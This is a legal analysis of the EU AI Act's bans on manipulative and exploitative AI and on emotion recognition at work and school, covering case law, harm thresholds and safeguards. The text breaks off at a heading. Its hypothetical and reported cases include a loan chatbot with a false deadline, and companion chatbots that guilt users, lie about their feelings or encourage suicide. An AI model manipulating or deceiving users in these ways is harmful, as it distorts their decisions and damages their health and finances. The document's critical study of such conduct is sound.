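Suppose a chatbot that sells loans falsely tells customers that tonight is their last chance to apply. A customer who had already chosen the loan makes the same decision anyway, so the false deadline has not distorted their behaviour. Another customer meant to compare offers and would have found a cheaper one. If the false deadline makes that customer sign at once, it satisfies both parts of the condition.

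### What counts as an impaired decision

In its Guidelines, the European Commission describes an informed decision as one based on knowledge and understanding of the relevant information, including the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's own behaviour. This resembles the definition that Franklin and colleagues proposed for Parliament's draft, but theirs also required the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission was right to leave that requirement out, because it would make every use of such a technique impair the decision by definition, and an authority would not have to prove the impairment separately.

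The ban concerns techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. An authority therefore has to compare how well people could decide with the technique and without it, and ignorance that exists in both situations does not count as impairment. Hardly any user of a shopping app, for example, could explain how its recommendations affect their behaviour, so few online decisions are fully informed to begin with.

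The Commission interprets an "appreciable" impairment as a substantial one that goes beyond minor or negligible effects, which may set the bar too high. The term comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's law on misleading and aggressive selling. Article 2 uses "appreciably" in its general definition of distortion, while Article 8, on aggressive selling, requires a practice to "significantly" impair the consumer's freedom of choice. If the two words differ in meaning, "appreciably" is presumably the weaker.

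### What the ban borrows from consumer law

The directive defines material distortion in almost the same words as the manipulation ban. The main differences are that the ban protects any person or group, not just consumers, and covers any decision, not just "transactional" ones such as whether to buy something. A voter or a patient can therefore rely on the ban. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noticed the resemblance in the Commission's first draft. They thought the ban would add little to existing law, because its harm requirement limited the value of covering non-economic decisions.

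Recital 29 describes the ban as complementing the directive, and the Commission treats the directive's case law as a source of inspiration. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), an Italian supermarket had advertised a laptop at a special price, but a customer who went there during the promotion found that it was not available. The Italian competition authority fined the companies responsible. The Court held that false or misleading information breaches the directive only if it is also likely to make the consumer take a transactional decision that they would not have taken otherwise. But the Court interpreted such decisions broadly, so that merely entering the shop counts as one.

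The Canal Digital Danmark case concerned a subscription with monthly and six-monthly charges, where the marketing highlighted the monthly one. IPPT's case summary, *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* (2016), quotes the Court's ruling that splitting a price in this way is misleading if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression of a good deal and change their decision. The national court must check whether those conditions are met. Even an offer that contains all the information the directive requires can mislead. An AI shopping assistant that puts the monthly price in its first reply and everything else behind a link highlights part of the price in much the same way.

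The Commission cites *Trento Sviluppo* for the principle that accurate information can be misleading. The judgment only quotes that principle from the directive, and *Canal Digital Danmark* illustrates it better.

The Commission also concludes from the case law that an authority need not prove that anyone's behaviour has changed, only that the technique is capable of changing it, judging by the circumstances, scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life effects. The wording of the ban makes this less certain than the Commission suggests. The directive prohibits practices that distort behaviour or are "likely" to distort it, whereas the manipulation ban requires the objective or effect of distorting it and applies "reasonably likely" only to the harm. A company could therefore argue that an effect must already have happened.

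The Commission's position is still stronger, because the ban also covers placing a system on the market, which may happen before anyone has used it. In addition, likely harm will often depend on a decision that is itself only likely.

Franklin and colleagues proposed that the ban should cover distorted preferences as well as distorted behaviour, because an AI system may change what people want long before it changes what they do. The legislators did not adopt this proposal. The Commission partly addresses the concern by counting interference with people's opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment, and by accepting that the harm may take time to appear. But the ban still does not cover a changed preference that is never likely to lead to a harmful decision.

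### The average person

Courts applying the directive decide whether a practice distorts behaviour by asking how it would affect the "average consumer", someone who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges and authorities use their own judgement to determine the typical reaction, so an authority does not have to show that a practice misled a certain percentage of customers. The Commission applies this test to the manipulation ban, where authorities should consider the average individual in the group that the AI system targets.

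The ban would achieve little if the average person were perfectly rational, because many manipulative techniques work by exploiting cognitive biases. The CJEU addressed this problem in its Compass Banca judgment of November 2024. From 2015 to 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered its borrowers insurance policies unrelated to their loans, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority believed that the way the bank presented, or "framed", the two products led customers to think they had to take both. The authority asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures and fined it EUR 4.7 million when it refused.

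On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether to model the consumer as *homo economicus*, the fully rational actor of classical economics, or as a person of "bounded rationality", who often decides without having all the information or without processing it properly. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024), an independent opinion that advises the Court, concludes that the average consumer need not be *homo economicus* and that the concept is flexible enough to include people of bounded rationality.

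The Court avoided both terms but accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that it must still be "duly established" that a practice, in the specific situation, materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour, so a risk of bias alone does not make it unfair. They consider this threshold rather high and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

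Applied to the manipulation ban, the judgment means that a company cannot argue that a sensible person would have seen through its chatbot's appeal to fear of loss, since sensible people have biases too. It also means that an authority cannot just name a bias and assume that it changed people's decisions.

The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues that the test is ultimately normative, because a judge who describes the average consumer's reaction also decides how much protection consumers should have. If so, an experiment in which 30% of users gave in to a technique would help an authority but could not settle the case. The post also points out that, besides biases, the Court considered that loan applicants are normally in need, that the contracts were complex, that the bank combined the two offers and that customers had little time. An authority investigating a sales chatbot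 could ask similar questions about its users.

### When every person gets a different message

The average-person test suits systems that exploit groups, but it can fail badly for systems that tailor their influence to each user. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a group and exploiting an individual. A system exploits a group by finding a factor that predicts many people's behaviour, such as their dislike of losses. To exploit an individual, it first has to learn that person's own weaknesses, often from intimate data.

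A system could send each of a thousand customers the message that customer finds hardest to resist. An average person might resist nearly all of these messages, so an authority that tested them one by one would find little wrong, even if the system had succeeded with most of the customers.

The Commission therefore allows authorities to take the perspective of a specific individual where taking that of an average individual proves difficult or ineffective. Its examples are highly personalised manipulation and harm to specific vulnerable groups. It bases this on the Act's wording, which refers to the behaviour of "a person" as well as that of a group.

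Consumer law gives this approach some support. In the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a telecommunications company gave one subscriber wrong information, which cost the subscriber money. According to IPPT's *Unfair commercial practices*, a collection of case summaries, the Court found that wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. But the case does not show that the law should measure the effect by one person's particular weaknesses.

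Using the individual as the benchmark could make companies liable for reactions they could not have expected. The directive protects them from this because, as Hinrichs and De Hert note, a practice is not unfair if it distorts only the behaviour of people who are less careful than average. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the individual standard only where the AI system used information about the person to influence them. If a company's software looks for people's weaknesses, the company has little ground to object when an authority takes those weaknesses into account.

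### Objective or effect

The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The Commission accepts that the objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the AI system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes "implicit objectives" that nobody has programmed. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's "intended purpose", the use for which the provider offers it. For example, designers might build flashing images and inaudible signals into a chatbot to push people into ruinous purchases. The design shows the objective, even if the manual describes the chatbot as a customer service tool.

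The ban can apply to a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider meant it to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and failed to take appropriate precautions.

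The word "objective" adds little if "effect" is read as broadly as the Commission reads it. An authority does not need to prove intent if it can show that a technique is capable of distorting behaviour. If it can show only intent, it still has to prove that significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and a technique that doesn't work will rarely cause such harm. A company's plans will probably matter mostly as evidence that its technique works.

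### Does "purposefully" require intent?

The ban covers unintended effects, yet it requires manipulative techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative. The 2021 draft required intent to distort behaviour, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that few vendors would admit to such intent. They pointed out that companies already sell stalking software as a tool for tracking children. They also noted that a vendor can sell a general system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. The Council dealt with much of this problem by adding "effect", but Parliament then partly brought it back by adding "purposefully".

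Under Recital 29, neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend significant harm. Nobody has to intend the distortion either, because the effect is enough. Whether somebody must intend to use a manipulative technique is still unsettled.

One answer, which *Beyond Accuracy* assumes, is that a person must have chosen the technique. This reading gives both words a function. A designer might deliberately exploit customers' fear of missing out, expecting a small rise in sales, and find that people empty their savings accounts. The technique would be purposeful even though the designer did not intend the distortion. But this reading excludes systems that learn to manipulate without anyone deciding that they should. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists three causes of such manipulation: flaws in training, personalisation that builds trust in the system, and design meant to keep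 users engaged.

The Commission, like Franklin and colleagues, instead looks for the purpose in the system's own behaviour. They read "purposefully" as separating a systematic pattern from an accident. Krook doubts that courts would attribute intent to software, and cites decisions in Europe and the United States that an AI system cannot be an inventor. In the British case, the court regarded the AI as a "highly sophisticated tool". The comparison has limits, because a patent grants rights that a person must hold, whereas under the ban the company pays the fine and "purposefully" may describe only how its product behaves.

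Another option is to infer intent from what people knew. Krook suggests looking at the designers' aims, the product's stated purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. For example, the companion app Replika advertised "an actual emotional connection", so its makers plainly intended users to become attached to it. Krook also discusses "oblique intent", an idea from criminal law that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham illustrated with a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king. Similarly, a developer may want only more subscriptions but know that its chatbot gets them by making lonely users feel guilty. If the developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, it is arguably manipulating those users on purpose.

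The text of the Act slightly favours the Commission. Grammatically, the AI system "deploys" the techniques, and the definition of an AI system allows for objectives that no human has set. Requiring human purpose would also restore much of the intent test that the Council had removed. But the recital is less clear than the Commission implies, because it keeps a sentence from the 2021 draft about when one can assume "an intention to distort behaviour". That sentence would be pointless if intention never mattered. The Commission's principle that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly also supports the reading that requires human purpose.

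Until the CJEU decides, an authority's safest first case would be against a provider that knew from tests or complaints that its system was manipulating people and did nothing, because such a case could succeed on any of these readings.

### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As with the manipulation ban, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must have happened or be reasonably likely. But Article 5(1)(b) does not require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

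| | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (general rule) | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Consumers | Anyone | People vulnerable due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Conduct | Lack of professional diligence | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting the vulnerability |
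| Impaired informed decision | Required | Required | Not required |
| Significant harm | Not required | Required | Required |

The Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce their capacity to make informed decisions. That is true of a small child whose AI toy offers rewards for climbing ever higher furniture, but it is less convincing for poverty. Someone in debt may understand that a loan is ruinous and take it because nobody else will lend to them. The difference between the bans makes more sense if Article 5(1)(b) is also meant to stop companies from exploiting a lack of alternatives, which they can do even when the victim understands the deal.

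When a practice seems to fall under both the manipulation ban and Article 5(1)(b), the Commission would look at its dominant aspect. If the technique works regardless of the victims' age, disability or situation, as rapidly flashing images would, the manipulation ban applies. If the system targets one of the protected groups, for instance by selling insurance to older people with reduced cognitive capacities, Article 5(1)(b) applies. Authorities will often prefer Article 5(1)(b) when they can choose, because they have less to prove.

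The Act protects only the vulnerabilities it lists. Parliament's 2023 version, which Franklin and colleagues quote, also listed people's "known or predicted personality traits", but the final Act omits them. A system that detects and exploits an anxious personality can therefore breach only the manipulation ban, unless the anxiety amounts to a disability.

The Commission also excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, whatever their social or economic position. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may qualify because they are social or economic circumstances, even though they, like loneliness, may not last. Excluding loneliness follows the wording of the Act, but it leaves many people with the weaker protection. Krook cites an EU-wide survey in which 13% of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time over the previous four weeks, and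 argues that lonely people are among those most at risk of manipulation by chatbots.

If a companion chatbot exploits a lonely 40-year-old, an authority has to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique and impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. If the user is a lonely 80-year-old, the authority could instead prove that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to age.

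## What counts as significant harm, and what must have caused it?

The manipulation ban's fourth condition is that the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the manipulated person, another person or a group of people. The Act does not define "significant harm". *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop paper on voice assistants, warns that the lack of a definition gives those who interpret the ban more discretion and creates legal uncertainty.

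### Which harms count

The Commission's Guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury and death. Psychological harm means damage to mental health or emotional well-being. The Commission acknowledges that it is harder to measure and may take a long time to appear. Financial and economic harm includes losing money and being shut out of financial services. One kind of harm often leads to another, as when an addictive app causes anxiety that disrupts someone's sleep.

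The victim may be someone who never used the system. Krook describes a British criminal case in which a man set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow after a chatbot assured him he would succeed. If the attack had succeeded, the Queen would have counted as "another person" under the ban.

To decide whether a harm is significant, the Commission suggests that authorities consider five factors:

- **Severity:** how serious the objective and observable effects are, including how different harms combine.
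- **Context and accumulation:** what state the person was already in, and what many small actions add up to.
- **Scale and intensity:** how many people the harm affects, and how strongly.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the victims are, for example, children, older people or people with disabilities, for whom a lesser harm may be significant.
- **Duration and reversibility:** whether the harm lasts or can be undone. Brief, reversible effects count for less unless they recur often.

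The Commission derives these factors by analogy from other EU law. It cites two judgments on protected nature sites, one about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other about a road near Galway in Ireland. The analogy helps in assessing irreversible damage, but it offers little guidance on how to compare a month of depression with the loss of someone's savings.

Death, serious injury and the destruction of property are clearly significant harms, and so is the harm from a system that encourages people to hurt themselves or commit violent crimes. Bruises and passing discomfort normally are not. Most financial harm falls between these extremes, and the Commission gives no figure for when it becomes significant. An authority that follows the five factors could reach different results for the same sum, because a loss of EUR 500 can be a minor inconvenience for one household but leave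 another unable to pay its rent.

The Commission also weighs benefits against harms. The stop-smoking chatbot, for example, may cause its users stress, but the gain to their health outweighs it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which the Commission cites on another point, quotes a similar definition, under which an action harms a person overall if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison, and the paper points out that a person's earlier state is a poor one, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them.

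This matters for companion chatbots. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health, as well as suicides allegedly linked to such systems. A user may feel less lonely in spring but be unable to cope without the chatbot by autumn. Whether that user is worse off depends on how the year would have gone without it. Benefits to other users should not count, since the test under the ban is whether a particular person or group has suffered harm.

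### From technique to decision, and from decision to harm

An authority has to establish that the technique leads to the distorted behaviour and that this behaviour leads to the harm. Both causal links hold if a loan chatbot's false deadline makes a customer sign at once and the interest then ruins them. If the customer instead loses their job a month later and would have defaulted on any loan, the first link still holds but the second probably fails.

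The harm must therefore result from something the victim does. On a strict reading, the ban does not cover a chatbot that insults a user until he becomes depressed, unless the insults also lead him to make a harmful decision, such as abandoning his treatment. This is odd for psychological harm, which often comes from the conversation itself. The Commission softens this requirement by referring to people who "behave in a way" they otherwise would not, as well as to decisions, so compulsively returning to an app could be enough.

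The Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link. That standard suits harm that has not happened yet. But if an authority alleges that a system has already harmed someone, a court may well require more than a plausible link, because the ban uses the word "causes".

A Belgian case shows how hard it can be to attribute harm to an AI system. A man killed himself after talking for six weeks to a chatbot called Eliza, which had encouraged him to do so and to join it in heaven. His widow blamed the conversations. Krook thinks that the ban would cover the case on one reading, but doubts that an authority could attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair.

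However, the ban does not require the technique to be the only cause of the harm. Krook also mentions a British coroner's finding that material recommended by social media platforms had contributed to a teenager's death. If a contribution is enough under the ban too, a victim's earlier illness does not break the causal link. The Commission leaves this open, though it matters a great deal for vulnerable people, because their condition makes the harm more significant but also lets the company argue that the condition caused it.

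The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's private life. It bases this exclusion on a sentence in Recital 29 about when an intention to distort behaviour can be assumed, which it reads as a rule about causation. The exclusion is fair, but the recital supports it less than the Commission implies.

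The words "reasonably likely" allow an authority to act before anyone has been hurt. The Commission sets no percentage and wants an objective judgement based on technical and scientific criteria. It does not explain whether the harm must be likely for each user or only for at least one of them. If a chatbot with five million users drives one in 10,000 of them to attempt suicide, the risk to any one user is small, but about 500 people will attempt it. In the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot, the ban applies if "certain users" can be expected to follow dangerous advice, which suggests that harm to a minority is enough. If the harm had to be likely for each user, the ban would not cover products that harm many people but pose a small risk to each one.

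### Do safeguards turn the ban into a duty of care?

The manipulation ban does not mention foreseeability or safeguards, but the Commission considers it "particularly relevant" whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures against it. The Commission recommends being open about how a system works and what it cannot do, giving users control, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards.

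Safeguards may make harm less likely, in which case they bear directly on the fourth condition and the text need not mention them. They may also excuse a company that did its best to prevent harm but failed. Excusing the company turns the ban into something like a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

The two uses lead to different results when a system with good safeguards still seriously harms someone. On the wording alone, the company has broken the ban if the other conditions are met, because the distorted behaviour has caused significant harm. Under the Commission's approach, the company could argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that it had taken every appropriate measure.

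There is a good case for the Commission's approach, because a company cannot prevent harm it cannot foresee and a heavy fine would be harsh for an accident. But Article 99 already tells authorities to consider a company's precautions and any negligence when they set a fine, so they could find a breach, order the company to correct the system and impose a small fine or none.

The Commission's approach is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an unacceptable risk. Article 5 is meant for practices that the legislators wanted off the market, whereas the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover risks that precautions can reduce to an acceptable level. Yet the Commission addresses its advice on precautions to companies whose systems "deploy such manipulative or deceptive techniques", which suggests that they could continue if they took care. A duty of care is a reasonable standard for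 manipulation that a system learned by accident, but a company that manipulates people deliberately should get credit for precautions only if they make serious harm unlikely.

### The safeguards test for sexual deepfakes

Article 5(1a) sets an explicit safeguards test for the two bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the test along with the bans. A provider whose system is meant to generate the forbidden material cannot rely on safeguards as an excuse. If the system has another purpose, but the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, the safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

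Recital 12 of the Omnibus gives examples of such safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating it. William Fry, an Irish law firm, infers in its commentary *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a provider could hardly rely on its terms of use alone. It advises providers to keep written assessments and test results, and to have a procedure for reports of misuse.

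An authority could argue from the new rules that the legislators deliberately left a safeguards defence out of the manipulation ban. The argument has some force, but rules written two years later, which expressly apply only to the new bans, are weak evidence of what the legislators meant in 2024. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's commentary, the Council and Parliament each added a ban of this kind to their own positions, and the final text set out the conditions in more detail than either. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, criticises the additions as rushed and made through the wrong procedure.

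The deepfake bans require no proof of harm, so ordinary image generators stay legal largely because of the safeguards test. The harm condition already narrows the manipulation ban, so adding a full safeguards defence would protect companies twice.

Still, Article 5(1a) offers the Commission a useful model. It distinguishes a system built for the forbidden purpose from one that foreseeably produces the forbidden result, and this distinction would fit manipulation well. The technical measures would be harder to apply, because a filter can examine a single image before the user sees it, but a chatbot may manipulate someone over weeks through individually harmless sentences. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 8 January 2027.

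### A companion chatbot under all four conditions

In a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions, to which users can become strongly attached. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. According to the Commission, the ban does not prohibit a companion that is merely human-like and engaging, but a companion can breach it if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

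A hypothetical companion app for adults is sold by subscription in the EU. Its developers trained it to keep conversations going, and it has learned to tell users who want to log off that it will be miserable without them and that their friends do not care about them. One user, aged 35, stays up talking to it most nights, stops seeing friends and gives up therapy, then suffers a severe depression that lasts a year. The company had received complaints about the same pattern and changed nothing.

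1. **Supply:** The company has placed an AI system on the market.
2. **Technique:** The chatbot regularly exploits guilt, which is manipulative, and lies about its feelings, which is deceptive. Because the company knew and did nothing, even a court that requires human purpose might accept that the manipulation was "purposeful".
3. **Distortion:** The user misjudges both the chatbot and the friends, and would otherwise have gone to bed and continued with therapy.
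4. **Harm:** A year of severe depression is serious and long-lasting, and losing sleep, friends and treatment plausibly caused it.

The app therefore breaches the ban. After the complaints, the company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. This is consistent with *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which found that dependence and negative emotions tended to arise across all forms of unhealthy reliance on companion apps, though the finding does not show which came first.

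If the app told users at all times that it is a machine without feelings, the charge of deception would be weaker. The result probably wouldn't change, though, because guilt can influence people even when they know it comes from a machine. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* reports that socially anxious users in particular may reveal more about themselves when they know they are talking to a machine. The company would have to show that the notice helped people log off.

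Better safeguards could change the result. If the company had retrained the chatbot to let users leave, and tests confirmed that it did, there would be no manipulative technique and no breach. If the chatbot still manipulated this one user into the same depression despite those steps, the Commission would probably excuse the company, but a court that applied the Act's wording strictly might not. Adding a helpline link beneath the same guilt-inducing messages should not excuse the company under either approach.

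If the user had only lost half an hour's sleep on some nights and felt irritable the next day, the harm would fall below the threshold, even if the app's messages and their effect on the user's decisions were the same. Several years of such lost sleep might be enough, because harm can accumulate. A shorter period might also be enough if the user were 14, but an authority would then more naturally use Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age.

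Finally, the depression might have a cause outside the app, such as the death of a parent. If the user would have become just as ill without the chatbot, it did not cause this harm, though the authority could still show that serious harm to other users was reasonably likely. People tell companion chatbots a great deal about their lives, and the company's defence is weaker if this user mentioned the death, because the Commission's example of an outside cause concerns events that are unknown and "beyond their interactions with the system". If the chatbot responded by discouraging the user from seeing a grief counsellor, that response would be part of the cause.

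### Is the threshold too high?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the harm requirement created loopholes in the Commission's first draft. They wrote that a cynic might suspect the Commission of caring more about its bans' rhetorical value than their practical effect. Their main complaint was that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. They compared this with the law on violence between partners, which increasingly addresses the whole relationship instead of isolated incidents.

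The final Act partly addresses this complaint. Recital 29 covers harm that accumulates over time, and the ban now mentions groups. Some critics of companion apps remain unconvinced. *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act*, an AI Laws blog post on the Character.AI case, argues that the Act deals poorly with systems that influence people's emotions over a long period. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". The recital's concept of accumulation is less useful when many small harms fall on different people than when they fall on the same person.

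If a shopping chatbot manipulates two million customers into overpaying by EUR 5 each, they lose EUR 10 million in total, but no individual customer loses a significant amount. The Commission counts the number of victims as a factor, but it also writes that the individual effects should always be "material and significant", which seems to exclude this case. The Act's wording could cover it, because it refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and a group can lose a significant amount even if none of its members does.

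Harm to democracy is even harder to bring under the ban. A chatbot that tricks 100,000 people into missing an election has damaged neither their health nor their finances. Recital 29 introduces those interests with the words "in particular", so an authority could argue that other interests count too. But the Commission treats harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals, and it prefers narrow interpretation, so a case based on democracy alone would be risky.

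The threshold also leaves out the loss of autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes "process harm", which manipulation always does because it subverts a person's deliberation, from "outcome harm", which may or may not follow. According to the paper, the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Yet the Commission gives the protection of autonomy as a main reason for the ban. A company may therefore undermine people's autonomy without breaching the ban, provided that it causes no other significant harm.

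Defenders of the threshold can reply that the ban carries the Act's highest fines and is only one law among several. Consumer law, for example, forbids misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution against serious harm with proportionality, the principle that a law should not burden people more than its aim requires. Without a harm threshold, a sales chatbot that talked a customer into buying shoes in the wrong colour could expose its maker to one of these fines. The threshold also protects harmless deception, such as the fake phishing emails that employers use to train staff.

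That reply works well for the shopping chatbot, because consumer law covers the overpayments, but less well for the election and for the companion app whose users lose a little sleep, where the influence may have nothing to do with a purchase. A high threshold is reasonable for the Act's heaviest fines, but the legislators could have added a second rule, with lower fines, for less harmful manipulation.

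## Which uses of emotion recognition are banned at work and in education?

The emotion recognition ban has no harm threshold, so its scope depends on the meaning of "infer", "emotions", "workplace", "education institutions" and "medical or safety reasons", none of which the Act defines. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The ban instead refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person", and the main disputes about its scope come from the difference between this wording and the definition.

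### Identifying and inferring

The ban mentions only inferring emotions, but the European Commission's Guidelines also apply it to identifying them, because inferring generally presupposes identifying. A system identifies an emotion when it compares someone's face or voice with a preprogrammed pattern, such as a stored template of an angry face. It infers one when it works out the emotion itself, typically with machine learning. The final part of *Recital 44* supports applying the ban to both, since it refers broadly to systems that "detect the emotional state of individuals". If only inference counted, a company could avoid the ban by using template matching, which intrudes on workers just as much.

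The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a commentary on this ban, says it is unclear whether the ban covers products that read emotions only as a side function, such as meeting transcription software that can also infer emotions. The Commission's examples largely answer this question for employers and schools. Exam software, whatever its main task, falls under the ban once an institution "also" uses it to detect emotions.

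How the ban applies to sellers is less clear. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that it covers a company placing a system on the market if the technology can infer emotions. Taken literally, this would include software sold only for market research. A sensible limit would be to apply the ban only to sellers who offer the emotion feature to employers or schools.

### Emotions, physical states and visible expressions

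Recital 18 of the Act lists 11 examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, contempt and amusement. The Commission treats the list as non-exhaustive and warns companies not to avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an "attitude". Its examples also include anxiety, boredom, interest and attention. Attention is a questionable example, because a student can follow a lecture closely without feeling any particular emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that nobody has clarified whether a mood counts as an emotion.

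Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the recital, so a camera that warns a lorry driver about drowsiness falls outside the ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a labour law commentary, describes a smart headband that monitors workers' brain waves and alerts them immediately to signs of fatigue or brief lapses into sleep. The headband is lawful under Article 5, although it is intrusive.

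Stress is harder to classify because it has both physical and mental symptoms, and the Act does not mention it. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission regards it as an emotion, since the Guidelines discuss stress monitoring under the ban's exceptions, and a physical state would not need an exception. An employer that monitors stress therefore has to show that the monitoring is necessary for medical or safety reasons, while this ban does not require the same for fatigue monitoring. Wolters Kluwer would require a proportionality assessment for fatigue too, but the Commission asks for one only where a system relies on an exception.

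A single device might measure both fatigue and stress. If a company turns the same signals into a "fatigue score" instead of a "stress score", it could argue that the ban does not apply, so an authority would need to examine what the score actually measures.

The recital also excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions and gestures. Software that detects a smile counts as emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion, such as happiness. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers could exploit this distinction by claiming that their emotion recognition systems merely detect expressions.

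Suppose a hotel uses software to count its receptionists' smiles, and the manager infers from a low count that a receptionist is unhappy. Under Recital 18, expressions come back within the definition if they are used "for identifying or inferring emotions", and the recital does not specify that the AI system must draw the inference. An authority could use this wording to argue that the ban applies. The hotel could reasonably reply that the ban covers only AI systems that infer emotions themselves.

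### Why typing rhythm counts and typed words do not

The Commission applies the ban only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, although Article 5(1)(f) does not contain this condition. Under the Act, biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gait, heartbeat, brain activity, eye movements or typing rhythm. The meaning of what a person writes is not biometric data, so the ban covers a system that infers an employee's mood from how they type an email but not one that infers it from the email's content.

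The Commission justifies the condition by arguing that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's high-risk rules and transparency duties. Those apply to "emotion recognition systems", which by definition use biometric data. The argument is strong because, without the condition, software that detects anger in emails would be illegal at work but would not count as an emotion recognition system anywhere else.

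The opposing argument starts from the fact that the legislators had a defined term available and did not use it in the ban. To show why the difference matters in practice, Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, describes an employer who receives a score classifying an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could come from a wearable device that reads brain signals or from an AI system that analyses the applicant's writing and online posts. Either way, the applicant faces the same label and the same decision-maker. Horiuchi argues that a rule tied to the source of the data invites circumvention, but also warns that a catch-all category of "mental data" would overregulate ordinary communication.

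A call centre that is banned from analysing the sound of its agents' voices can easily get around the ban by transcribing the calls and analysing the words. The Commission's reading is still likely to prevail in court, because it makes the Act coherent and fits the principle that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. But it gives little protection to people who do most of their work in writing.

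A second dispute concerns the definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this requirement, so the Commission concludes that a pulse sensor can produce biometric data even if nobody could identify the wearer from the readings. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that Recital 14 of the Act requires biometric data to be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR. That interpretation would take many emotion recognition systems out of the ban.

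The Act's drafting history supports the Commission's interpretation. According to *EU law and emotion data* (2023), Parliament's draft had a separate category of "biometric-based data" for physical, physiological or behavioural signals such as facial expressions, pulse and voice. The final definition of biometric data is broad enough to include these signals without a separate category. Reading the identification requirement back into the definition would exclude much of the technology the ban was meant to cover.

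### Does the ban cover intentions?

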